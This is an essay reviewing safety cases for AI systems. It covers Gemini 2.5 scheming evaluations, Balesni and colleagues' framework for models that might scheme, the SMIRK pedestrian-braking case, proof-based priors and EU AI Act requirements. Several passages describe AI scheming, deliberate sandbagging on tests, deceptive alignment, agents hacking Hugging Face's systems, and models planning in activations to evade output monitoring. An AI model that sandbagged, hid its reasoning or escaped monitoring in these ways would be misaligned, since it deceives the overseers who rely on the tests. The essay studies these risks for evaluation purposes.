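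Barrett and colleagues also disputed the claim that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release produced 45 minutes of erroneous orders. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike example is enough to make their point. A model with permission to change important software might cause severe harm through a single bad change that its overseers accept.

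The reviewers conclude that black-box tests alone can't support such a high-stakes decision. They ask for more diverse evidence, a description of the whole system and its surroundings, and evidence about how the company develops and manages its models. Evidence from the model's internals could help with sandbagging, but it could not fix the problem with the claim about stealth, which depends on how Google's staff and software would respond to a bad change.

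### Sketches for models that might scheme

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, break the risk into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will})$$

A developer with no good evidence about a factor has to treat it as 1. Balesni and colleagues base their main arguments on the first and last factors because they think alignment science is too immature for a safety case to depend on the middle one. The table shows what each argument relies on and where internal evidence might help.

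| Argument | Main evidence | Possible use of internals |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't scheme | It fails tests of scheming reasoning | Probes that detect sandbagging |
| It can't cause catastrophic harm | It fails tests of sabotage, hacking and self-replication | Probes that detect sandbagging |
| Safeguards would stop it | Testers who attack the safeguards fail | Probes that detect sandbagging |
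| It won't scheme (supporting argument) | It behaves well when testers stage temptations | Methods that reveal whether it is trying to tell staged temptations from real ones |

All the main evidence is behavioral, and the paper calls its proposal for probes speculative. It does mention that anyone who knows GPT-2's architecture and training data can conclude, without any test, that the model can't process audio. That explanation works because it rules out the ability on every input, and nobody has an explanation that does the same for scheming.

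Balesni and colleagues' main remedy for sandbagging is to train the model further on correct solutions to tasks very similar to the test tasks. If the model learns to solve these, deliberately failing the test tasks should become hard. This assumes that the model can't resist the training and that the solutions are at least as good as the best it can produce. Solutions from a model that was itself sandbagging would teach the weaker performance.

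Arguments from inability were easier to make in 2024 than they are now. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a developer could hardly argue that models like those are unable to do harm by hacking. Balesni and colleagues also wrote that if a model could plan a scheme entirely in its activations, nobody could argue that monitoring its output would catch sandbagging. Claude Mythos 5.2's improvement at solving problems without writing out its reasoning brings models closer to that ability and makes the missing probes more important.

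### A complete case for pedestrian braking

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it to publish a full safety case for its machine learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). The safety claims are based on tests, and the models "do not actively explain their outputs." The researchers valued interpretability in the safety argument itself, so they chose a simple accuracy measure that an assessor could follow.

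When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, part of a "safety cage", then rejects anything too unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A separate team tested the system on images that the developers had not used.

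| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector meets the limit on false detections only with the cage, but with the cage the system misses about 18 times as many pedestrians. Over all distances, 2,546 of the 2,762 misses the cage added were images of one simulated figure, a male construction worker. The figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the cage may have treated his work clothes as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues examine children as the most troublesome group, but within 80 meters children account for only 294 of the 2,972 misses, and the construction worker for nearly all the rest. A heat map of the detector would not have revealed the problem, because the detector usually found him.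 Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so the error is not corrected later.

SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 simulated encounters, but it still hit two pedestrians who started 15 and 20 meters ahead. The researchers repeated the encounters with small random changes, and SMIRK passed again. If all 50 runs were independent and typical of real use, they would put the failure rate below 5.8%. This is the same limit as for the fifty heat maps, but unlike the heat maps, the runs measure braking. The safety case includes all 34 documents that its method prescribes, but it would not support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters.

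### Proofs as a starting point

Zhao and colleagues define the role of internal evidence more precisely in their framework for neural networks. The assessor uses mathematical proofs about the network to set a prior confidence, then uses operating data to raise it. A verification tool takes an input with a known answer and proves that the network gives the same answer for every input within a certain distance. Suppose the inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and the proven stretches cover 99% of it. The failure rate is then at most 1% if the tool has no bugs and the correct answer doesn't change within a stretch. An assessor who is 90% sure that those conditions hold can start with 90% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1%.

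This gives the regulator a reason for her prior that she can inspect. But a SMIRK image has about 361,000 pixels rather than one dimension, so small neighborhoods around known images would probably cover almost none of the images a car's camera could capture.

Zhao and colleagues set a separate goal for interpretability but don't develop it. They suggest measuring it by the share of inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, on which the explanation agrees with a human's. That would measure how plausible the explanations are.

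### Criticism from established safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without most of its methods. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. They list the hazards, try to eliminate each one, reduce those they can't, and record who accepted the remaining risk. In AI safety cases, researchers mostly test whether a finished model misbehaves. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash.

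They also find structural errors. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

Their alternative starts from the goal that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophe, and considers two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The other is a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they argue separately about development, deployment and the period after deployment. They trace the ability to help with weapons to the training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model with human feedback, and then to reason about safety rules before answering, because feedback alone leaves some harmful answers. A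 named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

This structure is better for deciding what to do about a hazard, and it gives explanations a clear use, because engineers have to know where a hazard comes from before they can remove it. But the example takes its evidence from published research rather than from measurements of one model, so it illustrates the method without showing that any system is safe. The aircraft comparison is also limited, because nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data will alter a language model the way engineers can calculate how a thicker wing spar will behave. Good development decisions are therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than for aircraft, and AI developers have to rely more on tests.

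### Release decisions

The Gemini 2.5 report bases its conclusion about scheming on test scores. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind used the fuller safety case to decide whether to deploy the model or meant it only as research. Anthropic makes more use of internal evidence in its pre-release audits, mainly to diagnose faults. In the published examples from the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the models' outputs already showed the faults, and internal evidence supplied a likely cause or motive. None of these examples shows a developer using a clean internal audit to outweigh a bad test result.

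The people who sign a release decision also have to understand the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the evidence, because companies work under time pressure and AI now writes some of the documents. They propose that decision-makers defend a written statement of what they understand, and that assessors test whether they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise it. Prediction is the most useful of these for judging explanations. If an executive who has studied the heat maps can't predict which new scenes will make the car brake, she hasn't learned what she needs to know from them. The researchers have devised such tests but not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

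They add that companies building products on frontier models need a safety case for the model itself, which developers do not currently provide. An airline that uses an agent for refunds can test the agent on its own tasks but can't repeat the developer's internal audit.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets separate transparency and performance requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organizations that use it to interpret and appropriately use its output. The instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and providers must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that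 the provider has defined in advance.

A heat map might therefore help a provider with Article 13, but it can't replace the tests. The Act sets no general pass mark, so the provider has to justify the thresholds. These articles don't apply directly to the braking model, because the Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle approval law. EU lawmakers must take these articles into account when they write future rules under that law.

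As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act set August 2, 2026, as the date its rules would start for most high-risk uses, and August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Providers should check the law in force before relying on either timetable.

### A fragment of a safety case for the braking model

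Suppose the company wants to run its cars in one city, in daylight, when there is no snow. The table matches each piece of evidence to a claim it can support. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Result that defeats the claim | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails to brake in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters | 50,000 independent encounters with the release version, matching the operational profile | Two or more failures | Don't release; find the cause and start a new test |
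| The car avoids every pedestrian a careful driver would avoid | Staged and simulated scenarios, including the parked van | One avoidable collision | Stop, repair and rerun every scenario |
| The model doesn't depend on crosswalk stripes | Images with the stripes edited out, and staged crossings away from crosswalks | It fails to brake more often than after a harmless edit | Retrain and test more |
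| An update left pedestrian braking unchanged | The engineers' account of the change, and the same scenarios on both versions | The new version brakes later in any scenario, or not at all | Set the old record aside and test the new version |
| The model detects pedestrians in the same way at night | A comparison of its activations by day and night, checked with night tests | Night tests show more failures | Restrict the cars to daylight |
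| These pixels mattered most in this image | The heat map, checked by masking the pixels | Masking them doesn't change the output | Drop the map; the other claims stand |

Before the main test starts, the company should set its length and the number of failures it will tolerate. If it instead plans 30,000 encounters, extends the test to 47,400 after one failure, and extends it again to 63,000 after two, a model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would pass about 9% of the time, not the intended 5%. Allowing one failure in 50,000 encounters keeps that risk below 5% and rejects fewer good models than requiring no failures in 30,000. A model that fails a tenth as often as the claim allows would pass the longer test 91% of the time and the shorter one 74% of the time.

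If the model fails once in the 50,000 daytime encounters and passes the scenario tests, the regulator can approve it for daylight. The company also has 1,000 clean encounters at night and a favorable internal comparison. The night encounters alone show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, thirty times the claimed limit, so the regulator keeps the daylight restriction. The comparison could still reduce the number of clean night encounters needed if the company could show that such comparisons are reliable enough to raise the regulator's prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of gradual release, in which the company relaxes operating limits as evidence accumulates.

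After release, 100 cars running for 12 hours of daylight a day would meet about 30,000 pedestrians in 250 days. At the claimed limit, the company should expect three failures. The chance of eight or more would be about 1%, so eight would be a clear reason to withdraw the cars. But a model that fails three times as often as the limit allows would have only about a two-in-three chance of reaching eight. The company should therefore investigate every failure as it happens, and suspend the service after any that injures someone until engineers know whether the other cars have the same fault.
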